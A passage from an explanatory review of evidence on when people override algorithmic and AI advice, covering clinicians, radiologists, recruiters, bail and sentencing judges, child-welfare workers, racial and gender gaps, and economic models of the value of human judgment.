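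That is better than chance. The doctors had been right in only 22 percent of these disagreements, so picking the same number of overrides at random would have produced about 20 correct ones. They had some ability to tell when the model was wrong, but they overrode it far too often to benefit from that ability.

The citations strongly affected which answers doctors accepted. When doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched in 77 percent of cases if they thought a citation supported its answer, and in 34 percent if they thought none did. But citations also led doctors to give up correct answers. When the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the model, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

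Even when doctors disagreed with the model and thought its citations didn't support its answer, the model was right 50 times and the doctors 25 times. On these questions, doctors would have done better to follow the model whether or not they found its citations convincing.

However, these were exam-style questions with no patient to examine. A doctor with a real patient might notice something that an exam question would leave out, so her overrides could be better than those in the experiment.

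### Wrong advice planted on purpose

Other researchers have inserted errors into AI advice to see whether doctors would catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors.

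Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it was wrong, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the effect of reading a wrong answer may be larger.

Every doctor in this trial could use the model, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. Doctors without a model scored only 43 percent in the earlier Pakistani trial, so advice that was wrong half the time may still have been better than no advice. However, the two trials could have differed in cases and grading.

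Radiologists have done much worse in a similar test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

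This result seems to contradict that of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI too little weight. One likely reason is that Dratsch and colleagues first gave their participants a run of perfect advice. Another is that their advice was a definite category, which is easier to copy than a probability. The experiments also measure different things, since a radiologist can underuse advice on average and still follow it when it is wrong.

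Explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of it. The misleading citations in the dermatology experiment are a similar problem. An explanation can help a doctor spot a bad answer, but it can also make the answer more persuasive.

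### Effort and tolerance for risk

People may also stop looking carefully when they trust the advice. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in a 2022 paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received.

Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. They spent less time on each resume and were more likely to select whichever candidate the AI recommended. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and improved as they went along. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

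This result matters most when an employer relies on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, because a better algorithm may make them less likely to look for any. It doesn't mean the employer should buy a worse algorithm. If the better one is accurate enough, the employer could follow it directly and save the recruiters' time.

A risk score can also change how much risk people will accept. In experiments published in 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants made better predictions when they saw a risk score, but they still did worse than the score alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's.

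In a 2021 study of simulated bail hearings and government loans, Green and Chen then asked 2,140 people to make decisions instead of predictions. Seeing a score made people react more strongly to risk in the bail cases. In the loan cases it made them more cautious about risk overall, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. The score was meant to help people predict, but it also changed their payoff judgment, meaning how they weighed a bad outcome against the good a loan could do.

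In real courts in Kentucky and Utah, advice had the opposite effect and made judges more lenient. Participants in an online experiment won't face a newspaper story if they release the wrong person, so they don't need official advice to protect them from blame.

### Stakes, habit and time

The lack of real consequences may matter less for diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference. Their participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had read the same X-rays for patient care at Stanford.

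The use of written cases is a bigger limitation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of spoken consultations, notes that most randomized evidence on language models comes from fixed text. In a written case, someone has already asked the patient the right questions and written down the answers, which removes the part of the job where a doctor is most likely to learn information the model doesn't have.

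Experiments are also too short to show what happens when a tool becomes familiar. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but that fell to 12 percent by the second year.

The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have begun checking it less carefully, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the period, which would give them a reason to hurry. Patients' death rates did not change, but they are too crude a measure to rule out more missed clots or unnecessary treatment.

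Goldsmith-Pinkham reports some evidence on overrides in the other direction, where the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not. In 54 percent of follow-up scans within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. Many of those overrides could have been false alarms, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots, and patients who get a second scan may differ from those who don't.

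### How often combinations win

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but it means that the combination did not usually outperform both.

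Combinations showed performance losses when the task was to make a decision, such as classifying an image or predicting an outcome. Bail, hiring and diagnosis all fall into this category. Combinations did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text, though far fewer experiments covered such tasks.

Combining people with AI usually improved on the people's results when they were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Epocrates's summary, that collaboration makes things worse when the model is stronger, is true only in comparison with the model alone. Doctors with GPT-4 did no worse than doctors without it, though they still scored far below GPT-4 alone.

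We would expect this pattern if people keep the final say and move only part of the way toward the AI's advice. Their results then tend to fall between what they and the AI would each achieve alone. They can beat both only if they are good at telling whether they or the AI is right in a particular case, which is easier when they understand the task better than the AI does.

More recent work on diagnosis has not overturned this conclusion. *AI Consilium* cites pooled results by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone, although the benefit varied widely and publication bias may have inflated it. It also describes a second GPT-4 trial, on managing patients' care. Doctors with the model scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model alone.

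Combining the doctors' judgment with the model's could still have improved accuracy. In the dermatology experiment, at least one of the two, the doctor's first answer or the model's, was right in 692 of the 736 decisions (94 percent). Someone who always knew which to believe would have beaten the model by more than 6 percentage points, but the doctors' final answers were about 5 points less accurate than the model's.

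## Whether overrides widen or narrow gaps between groups

Two groups can fare differently under the same risk score for three reasons. The score may be biased, rating one group as riskier than another with the same real chance of misconduct. People may override a fair score more often for one group. Or the groups may differ in actual risk, in which case a fair score would produce a gap even if everyone followed it.

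Suppose a court sees 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. An algorithm recommends releasing 900 of the white defendants and 850 of the Black defendants, all with the same low risk score. Judges jail everyone else, and they also jail 10 percent of the white defendants and 20 percent of the Black defendants recommended for release. They therefore release 810 white and 680 Black defendants, a gap in release rates of 13 percentage points. Following the algorithm's advice in every case would have produced a gap of 5 points. If 30 of the 50 additional Black defendants not recommended for release really were too risky, and the other 20 were as safe as the people with low scores, then 3 points of the gap come from real differences in risk, 2 from a biased score and 8 from unequal overrides.

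Overrides can also narrow a gap without any insight. Let a be the share of a group recommended for release, h the share of those people whom judges jail anyway, and l the share of the others whom judges release anyway. The group's release rate is a(1 − h) + (1 − a)l. If h and l are the same for both groups, the gap between their release rates is

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − h − l).

The second factor always lies between −1 and 1, so overriding at equal rates never widens the score's gap and usually narrows it. Judges who tossed a coin for every defendant would produce no gap. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that people noticed and corrected a bias in the score.

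### Gaps in unaided decisions and in scores

Judges treated groups unequally before they had algorithms to override. In 2018, the economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied defendants whom bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia had released in close decisions. If judges held Black and white defendants to the same standard, the two groups should have been about equally likely to be rearrested. The white defendants were rearrested more often, which suggests that judges released Black defendants only at a lower level of risk. In 2022, Arnold, Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated that about two thirds of the racial gap in New York City's release rates remained among defendants with the same risk of misconduct.

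Algorithmic scores can also be racially biased. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* tested a machine-learning model on New York City data. Although the model did not use race as an input, it recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77 percent of the racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, based on a widely used pretrial tool, had a similar bias. One likely cause is that criminal records partly reflect the decisions of police and prosecutors. Stevenson and Doleac point out that a count of past convictions may reflect unequal enforcement as much as actual offending.

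### Kentucky's uneven leniency

Kentucky provides the clearest evidence that overrides can widen a gap. In a 2024 version of the Kentucky study, Albright compared Black and white defendants before and after the state began recommending no money bail in 2011. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4, compared with 5.3). If judges had followed the points table, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, up from about 1 point before the recommendations.

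The advice increased the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. This gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores, so differences in scores did not cause it.

Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the advice, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had a share of Black defendants 10 percentage points higher increased lenient decisions by about 4 percentage points less.

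Even if every judge treats both races alike, a racial gap in override rates can arise when judges who override more often see a larger share of Black defendants. Suppose one judge sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants with lenient recommendations and overrides 10 percent of the recommendations for each group. A second judge sees 500 of each group and overrides 40 percent for both. Together they override the recommendations for 21 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants.

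Albright suggests that official advice may protect judges less from blame in racially mixed places. That is plausible, but those places differ in other ways too, and the link between a judge's caseload and response to the advice is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural. The results also don't show whether judges who resisted the advice were right about their defendants' risk.

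### Race, sex and class in sentencing

In the 2019 draft of their Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score for nonviolent felonies changed the racial gap in sentences statewide, although they could not rule out a 12 percent relative increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences.

Overrides still differed by race. When defendants scored too high to be recommended for a sentence without prison or jail, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give such a sentence to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Among defendants with low scores, judges' decisions did not differ significantly by race.

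The racial gap in sentencing grew in the half of courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. There, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences grew about 17 percent longer. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to Black defendants' higher scores and partly to judges, who more often overrode the score to give white defendants a lighter sentence.

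Ending overrides might not have narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the score, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants'. The increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the simulation gave some low scorers a short jail term instead of no incarceration. A difference in scores matters less when the punishments on either side of the cutoff are closer together.

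To test whether judges were correcting the score's predictions, the researchers built a second risk model from the defendants' records. Its predictions were unrelated to which recommendations judges overrode. Judges were more likely to spare women, unemployed people and the young. That looks more like mercy than better prediction, though judges could have known about risks that neither model captured.

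Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Yi-Jen Ho, a professor of management science, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offenses, fraud and larceny. The release refers to AI, but the tool was probably the same points table. Ho found that judges rejected advice to avoid incarceration more often when the offender was Black. As a result, Black offenders were 6 percent less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative punishment, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Judges had treated women more leniently than men, and the advice reduced that gap.

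Both Virginia studies found that Black defendants benefited less from judges' discretion. Ho found this difference among people with low scores, while Stevenson and Doleac found it only among those with higher scores.

Ho also reports that 14 percent of low scorers reoffended when the judge followed the advice, compared with about 26 percent when the judge chose incarceration. He concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. But the judges may have incarcerated the riskier people, or jail may have made those people more likely to reoffend. If the judges did recognize who was riskier, some of the racial difference in their overrides could reflect information about risk.

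An experiment can remove that ambiguity by giving judges the same case with only the defendant's background changed. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2019) did this with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Adding the same risk information made the judges less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score may have triggered stereotypes about poor people.

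Other officials exercise some discretion before the judge sees a score. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, many of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers can formally override a recommendation or influence the answers that go into it. The score there depends partly on whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer was willing to count work that the defendant did not report for taxes, which a stricter officer might not. If a jail guard never arranges the pretrial interview, the defendant gets no score, and the judge may assume the defendant refused to cooperate. A study that compares only scores with judges' decisions would miss any group differences that arise at these earlier steps.

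### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Child protection lies outside bail, hiring and medicine, but it offers unusually strong evidence on this question, including evidence from a randomized trial and from a software fault that displayed wrong scores. Workers receive a report that a child may be in danger and decide whether to send an investigator.

Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a score from 1 to 20 for each child reported. It is the higher of two scores, one predicting whether the child will be removed from home and the other whether the child will be reported again. Workers need a supervisor's approval to turn down an investigation when the removal score is 18 or more.

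For a time, the software filled in some facts incorrectly, often as zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They could notice that a score didn't fit because they had access to the family's records and the caller's account. However, most of the errors were small, and the workers' success doesn't show that they could improve on a correctly calculated score. The paper found that introducing the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial and economic gaps.

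Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues then compared the workers' decisions with those that would have followed from the score alone. The county later supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it to rerun the study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the share of reported children selected for investigation when workers had a choice.

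| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers' overrides kept the racial gap far below what the score alone would have produced. But the gap was almost the same as before the county had a score, so the overrides mainly kept the score from widening it.

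Following the score alone would also have meant investigating more children, so the comparison is uneven. By a rough calculation from the published counts, investigating every child in the "mandatory" group and enough of the other high scorers to match the workers' overall rate would produce a gap of between 15 and 16 points, still about twice the workers' gap. Some of the remaining difference could arise simply because workers often departed from the score, since overrides at equal rates across groups shrink a gap whether or not they are good decisions.

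The data don't show whether the workers' choices were more accurate than the score. In the original analysis, the score was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the workers were right for 50.4 percent and the score for 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also point out that investigations can affect the outcomes used to measure accuracy, and that workers were trying to do more than predict those outcomes.

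### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could see a score predicting the child's removal from home within two years. The score came from a regression trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. It summarized the family's history but did not use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the score lacked. They received no recommendation to investigate.

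Children whose cases came with a score had 21 percent fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate fell just short of statistical significance, but the improvement in a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was significant. The workers did not investigate more families or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Their notes mentioned family structure and changes over time more often, which suggests that the score helped them make better use of other information.

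Among children with below-average risk scores, teams working without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. Here the score seems to have reduced a racial gap in workers' decisions, whereas in Allegheny County workers had reduced the gap that following the score would have produced.

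The trial included only 170 Black children, though, and as few as 23 in some of the groups being compared. Grimon and Mills found no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams now investigated less, but with so few children they could easily have missed one. An investigation can protect a child as well as intrude on a family, so a smaller gap in investigations isn't automatically an improvement.

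The score also appeared to reduce differences in later harm between racial, ethnic, sex and income groups by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, but the researchers withdrew it after tracing it to a problem with a software command.

No group of families had its cases decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills used simulations to estimate how the score would have done without workers. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and that the workers limited extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. This is stronger evidence that people and algorithms complement each other than most bail studies offer, but the comparison with full automation rests on assumptions, not on the randomization.

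### Cost in place of need

A score can be accurate and still be biased if it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which its designers treated as a measure of need. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the Black patients got lower scores. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

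The company behind the algorithm replied that doctors were also supposed to consider other information. Grimon and Mills, who cite the study, say experts can partly correct such biases. But the doctors in this case corrected only a small part. A doctor who knows a patient well may see that a low score is wrong, but she has little chance to override it if the score keeps the patient's file from reaching her. Albright adds that, given Kentucky's results, it is unsafe to assume doctors would cancel out the bias. Having the algorithm predict illness instead of cost would address the cause directly.

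### Gender and race in hiring

Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Without AI scores, evaluators rated women lower than men. Showing evaluators the applicants' scores closed that gap. Women were also more likely to complete an application when they knew that AI would assess it. The experiments measured ratings and applications, so they don't show whether evaluators were right when they still disagreed with the AI.

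Giving employers more information can reduce discrimination when they would otherwise guess. Stevenson and Doleac cite studies in which hiding applicants' criminal records lowered the hiring rate for Black applicants, apparently because employers used race to guess who had a record. An unbiased score could replace some of these guesses.

People may do little to correct a biased score. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened resumes with simulated AI advice. With no advice or neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they favored it too, in up to 90 percent of decisions. The participants were online, and recruiters who answer for their choices might be more careful.

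The choice of algorithm can affect gaps between groups more than any override does. In the resume-screening study by Li and colleagues, an algorithm that explored unfamiliar applicants chose far more Black and Hispanic candidates than the recruiters did, while one that picked the applicants most likely to be hired chose fewer than the recruiters did. Overrides that moved choices toward the recruiters' usual picks would lower the share of Black and Hispanic candidates under the first algorithm but raise it under the second.

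### What decides the direction

Whether overrides widen or narrow a gap depends largely on whether the score or the person has the larger gap to begin with. Allegheny's workers narrowed the gap because the score's gap was larger than their own. The Colorado score and the hiring scores narrowed gaps where people's own judgments were more unequal than the scores. Kentucky is an exception. The gap there was small before judges received the advice and would have stayed fairly small if they had all followed it, but it grew because some judges accepted the advice much more readily than others.

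The effect of overrides also depends on whether people can see what is wrong with a score. Hotline workers could check the score against the family's file and a new allegation. Participants in the resume experiment had little way of knowing that the AI favored one race, and doctors may never see the patients left out because of a cost-based score.

To find the source of a gap, a court or agency needs to record the original recommendation, the final decision and who made it, and then compare people with the same score. It also needs to record outcomes, because treating people with the same score equally is still unfair if the score is biased. In Kentucky, most of the gap came from differences between judges in different counties, so training judges to treat the defendants in their own courtrooms alike would leave most of it in place.

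## What the evidence implies for the economic value of judgment

Some economists argue that cheaper prediction can make human judgment more valuable, even though we might expect employers to pay people less when machines get better at part of their job. Override studies seldom measure what these economists mean by "judgment", so the poor record of most overrides may not be evidence against their argument.

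### Judgment as knowing the payoffs

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard description of a decision under uncertainty. Someone chooses an action, x, without knowing the true state of the world, θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ). A prediction, s, tells her how likely each state is. She should choose the action with the highest value of

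∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

which is the average payoff over the possible states, weighted by their predicted likelihood. Textbooks usually assume that she already knows u. Agrawal and colleagues assume that she has to work it out, which takes time and effort, and they call this work judgment. To keep it apart from the everyday sense of the word, it helps to call it **payoff judgment**: deciding how much each kind of error or outcome matters, as distinct from predicting which will occur.

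Suppose a bank has to approve or refuse a credit card payment without knowing whether it is fraudulent. The bank needs to know both the chance of fraud and how bad each mistake would be. If approving a fraud costs $200 and refusing an honest customer costs $10 in lost goodwill, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 4.8 percent chance of fraud (10/210). The bank has to judge the $10 cost itself, because a fraud detector predicts only the chance of fraud.

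*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses a simple model to show that better predictions make some judgments about payoffs more valuable and others less. In an example with invented numbers, a surgeon can wait, for a payoff of 0, or operate, for a payoff of 10 if the patient has a disease and −20 if not. Half of these patients have the disease, so operating without a prediction averages −5, and she waits. Sometimes she notices that a patient would benefit unusually well from a needed operation, which raises its payoff to 22, or that a patient is frail, which lowers it to −2. The table shows how much she gains per patient from noticing each fact.

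| What the surgeon notices | With no prediction | With a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large benefit | 1, because she operates instead of waiting | 0, because she would operate on the ill patients anyway |
| Frailty | 0, because she would wait anyway | 1, because she avoids a loss of 2 for the half who are ill |

Better prediction makes people more willing to act, so the skill of spotting reasons to hold back becomes more valuable and the skill of spotting reasons to act becomes less valuable. Adam Hart, the nurse who saw a dialysis catheter and refused to give his patient intravenous fluid, had the first skill. In the surgeon's case, the two changes cancel out. For someone equally good at spotting reasons to operate and reasons not to, better prediction raises the overall value of judgment only if the loss from a needless operation is more than twice the gain from a needed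 one.

The claim that prediction raises the value of judgment holds in the 2019 paper only if judgment is not too difficult. A later model, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), assumes that only some tools for thinking complement judgment.

The argument also has consequences for pay. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, cite research on call centers in which an AI tool raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices and less skilled workers, with little effect on the most skilled. They argue that experienced agents had been better at predicting which answer would help a customer, and that the tool gave everyone that ability. They expect the best workers to gain most where workers differ mainly in payoff judgment. On this view, a good job test is more likely to lower the pay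 of a veteran recruiter who earns extra for picking people who stay than of one who knows which kinds of worker the firm needs.

### What override studies measure

Most override studies compare how well people and algorithms rank cases by the chance of a recorded outcome. A judge who does badly in a same-rate comparison has ranked defendants badly. She may still know how harmful a week in jail is compared with a missed hearing, so her result does not refute Agrawal and colleagues.

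The evidence counts against paying for discretion to get better predictions. Courts and employers often defend discretion by saying that an experienced person can tell who will cause trouble, but the evidence suggests otherwise for most of the judges and managers in these studies.

Judgment about payoffs doesn't always require overrides. A court that thinks violent crime matters more than missed hearings can choose a score that predicts violence and set the cutoff accordingly. It then makes that judgment once, in public, and applies it to everyone. Overrides are appropriate when nobody could have written down the payoff beforehand, such as the harm of a standard treatment to a patient with failed kidneys.

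Using payoffs to defend overrides after the fact is dangerous because some set of values will justify almost any decision. A judge can say she released a risky defendant out of concern for the defendant's children, or jailed a safe one out of concern for the victim. The defense is more convincing when the judge states her goal in advance and then does better on it than the algorithm.

### What discretion is worth

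The value of discretion over a set of cases is

V = C·g − W·l − A,

where C is the number of correct overrides and g the average gain from each, W is the number of wrong overrides and l the average loss from each, and A is the cost of the attention that people spend on all the cases, including those they leave alone.

In a hypothetical court, ten judges have equal caseloads. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, one judge lowers misconduct by 2 percentage points and the other nine raise it by 3. If all ten have discretion, misconduct rises by an average of (9 × 3 − 2)/10 = 2.5 points. If only the first judge has discretion and the others follow the algorithm, misconduct falls by an average of 2/10 = 0.2 points. These figures resemble those from the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues found that about a tenth of judges beat the algorithm.

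The two policies differ by 2.7 points, all of which comes from restraining the nine weaker judges. Keeping the good judge's discretion adds only 0.2 points, so a court that can't identify her loses little by automating all ten judges' decisions.

Finding the judge who does better than the algorithm takes many cases with known outcomes. Suppose that 16 percent of released defendants offend, that the court has results for 600 people released by each judge, and that it knows the algorithm's rate exactly. The standard error of each judge's rate is then about 1.5 percentage points. If the court leaves discretion to every judge whose record looks better than the algorithm's, the good judge will keep it 91 percent of the time and each bad one about 2 percent of the time. The expected fall in misconduct is 0.12 points, a little over half of what the court would achieve if it knew every judge's true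 rate.

With only 150 released defendants per judge, the same rule would raise misconduct by about 0.28 points, because one or two of the nine weaker judges would usually pass by luck. A stricter standard would avoid most of that harm but would usually also exclude the good judge. The mid-Atlantic judges averaged about 610 cases each in three and a half years, and some of those defendants stayed in jail, so a new judge there would need years to demonstrate her skill.

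The cost of attention matters more in a hospital, where one doctor may face hundreds of alerts. In another invented example, a doctor reviews 1,000 cases at a cost of $10 each. She makes 30 correct overrides that gain $1,000 each and 15 wrong ones that lose $1,000 each, for a net value of $5,000. If she reviewed only the 300 cases where the algorithm's predictions are least certain, she might make 25 correct overrides and 8 wrong ones. She would miss five correct overrides, but the net value would rise to $14,000.

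Agrawal and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2018 model. There, a manager's judgment gets worse as she monitors more kinds of decisions, so she does best to monitor those with the largest hidden costs and opportunities. She leaves the rest to the machine, even where her input would have improved them. Agrawal and colleagues say the machine has real authority over these decisions, although she keeps formal authority.

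### Restricting who overrides, or how often

The ten-judge example suggests giving discretion only to people with a proven record. The best support is that, among the mid-Atlantic judges, results in one half of a judge's cases predicted results in the other half. This makes the policy plausible but does not test it directly. A court might also find it awkward to take discretion away from nine elected judges and leave it with the tenth. It could instead send the most uncertain cases to the tenth judge.

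A cap on overrides avoids ranking people. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. Its setting is homelessness services, where the default rule gives scarce housing to the neediest household, but a caseworker may think another household would benefit more.

Suppose she has one override to use in two decisions. Half of the time the default is already the best choice, and otherwise an override gains 10 units on average. An override saved for the second decision is therefore worth 5, so she should use it on the first only for a gain of at least 5. With more decisions and more overrides, the same reasoning gives a threshold that depends on how many of each remain:

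threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

Here τ is the number of decisions left, counting the current one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total welfare she can expect from that point on. Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often she should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their overall size. She should save her overrides for the few cases that offer enormous gains, if there are such cases, as when housing averts an immediate danger, and use them early if the gains are all similar.

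In St. Louis data, caseworkers' overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, and shifted toward the types of housing with recent vacancies. The researchers treat these patterns as descriptive only, because staffing and intake schedules could also produce them.

The model assumes that the caseworker judges each gain accurately, but studies of overrides give us reason to doubt this. A caseworker who mistakes a missing telephone number for a sign of danger will use all her overrides on the wrong people. A cap would still limit how many people she affects. That fits the evidence from hiring, where the managers who made the most overrides hired the workers who left soonest.

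### Splitting the cases

Another option is to let the algorithm decide the cases that are easy for it and give people the rest, as the radiology experiment suggested. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested such a division with members of the public, who judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in mid-2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

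The researchers first measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence. When the AI rated a statement 50 percent likely to be true, its estimate was no better than a coin toss, but people who saw it were right 62 percent of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had copied its answer. The best policy was to use the AI's answer for any statement it rated below 33 or above 69 percent likely to be true. The researchers then tested this policy and several others in a second round of the experiment, with 80,000 assessments.

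In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web search. The table gives the percentage of statements classified correctly.

| Who decides | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5.6 Sol (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI, every statement | 68.9 | – |
| People who see the AI's estimate, every statement | 72.3 | 83.0 |
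| AI alone, every statement | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7 | – |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9 | 86.7 |

Dividing the work between people and GPT-4o produced better results than either achieved alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added almost nothing. Adjusting the division to how accurate or diligent each participant had been also helped little. This gives some reason not to expect too much from personalized discretion, though judges may differ from one another more than these participants did.

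With the newer model, the share of statements worth giving to people falls from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the gain over the AI alone from giving people those statements falls from 2.3 to 0.4 points. Letting people decide everything would now do 3.4 points worse than the AI alone. Much as with the ten judges, discretion in every case produces a large loss, while discretion limited to the right cases produces a small gain.

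These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The task also gave people a search engine but no private information, so a doctor who can examine the patient has more to add. But people may have even less room to improve on the new model than it appears, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

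An employer that leaves final decisions to people might also want a different algorithm. Bryan and Gans (2026) argue in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* that training an AI for the highest overall accuracy is generally a mistake if people will combine its predictions with other information. For example, a hospital whose doctors already recognize obvious heart attacks might prefer a model that is slightly worse on those and better on the puzzling cases.

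### Using people's opinions as data

A hospital can also use what its doctors know without giving them the final decision. Alur and colleagues did this by adding doctors' decisions to the predictions for groups of bleeding patients whom the algorithm couldn't tell apart.

Suppose the algorithm gives 100 patients the same 40 percent risk. Doctors would admit 50 of them and send the other 50 home. Of these, 30 in the first group and 10 in the second turn out to be serious cases. Using the doctors' opinions changes the prediction to 60 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second, which reduces the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.20. Alur and colleagues prove that for a set of patients like these 100, the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance between opinion and outcome, apart from a small term for any predictive power the algorithm still has within the set.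 Here the covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.04, which matches the example. If the doctors' opinions had been unrelated to the outcomes, the prediction would have stayed at 40 percent for all 100 patients.

The gain from combining people's estimates with the AI's depends on what people know. In the fact-checking experiment, an ideal combination would have been right 75.3 percent of the time, barely better than the 74.9 percent from dividing the statements between people and the AI.

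People may also change their behavior when they no longer make the final decision. Those who expect the model to give their opinions less weight can exaggerate them. Agrawal and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that every override gives the machine an example to learn from, so workers who expect it to replace them have a reason to give it bad examples deliberately.

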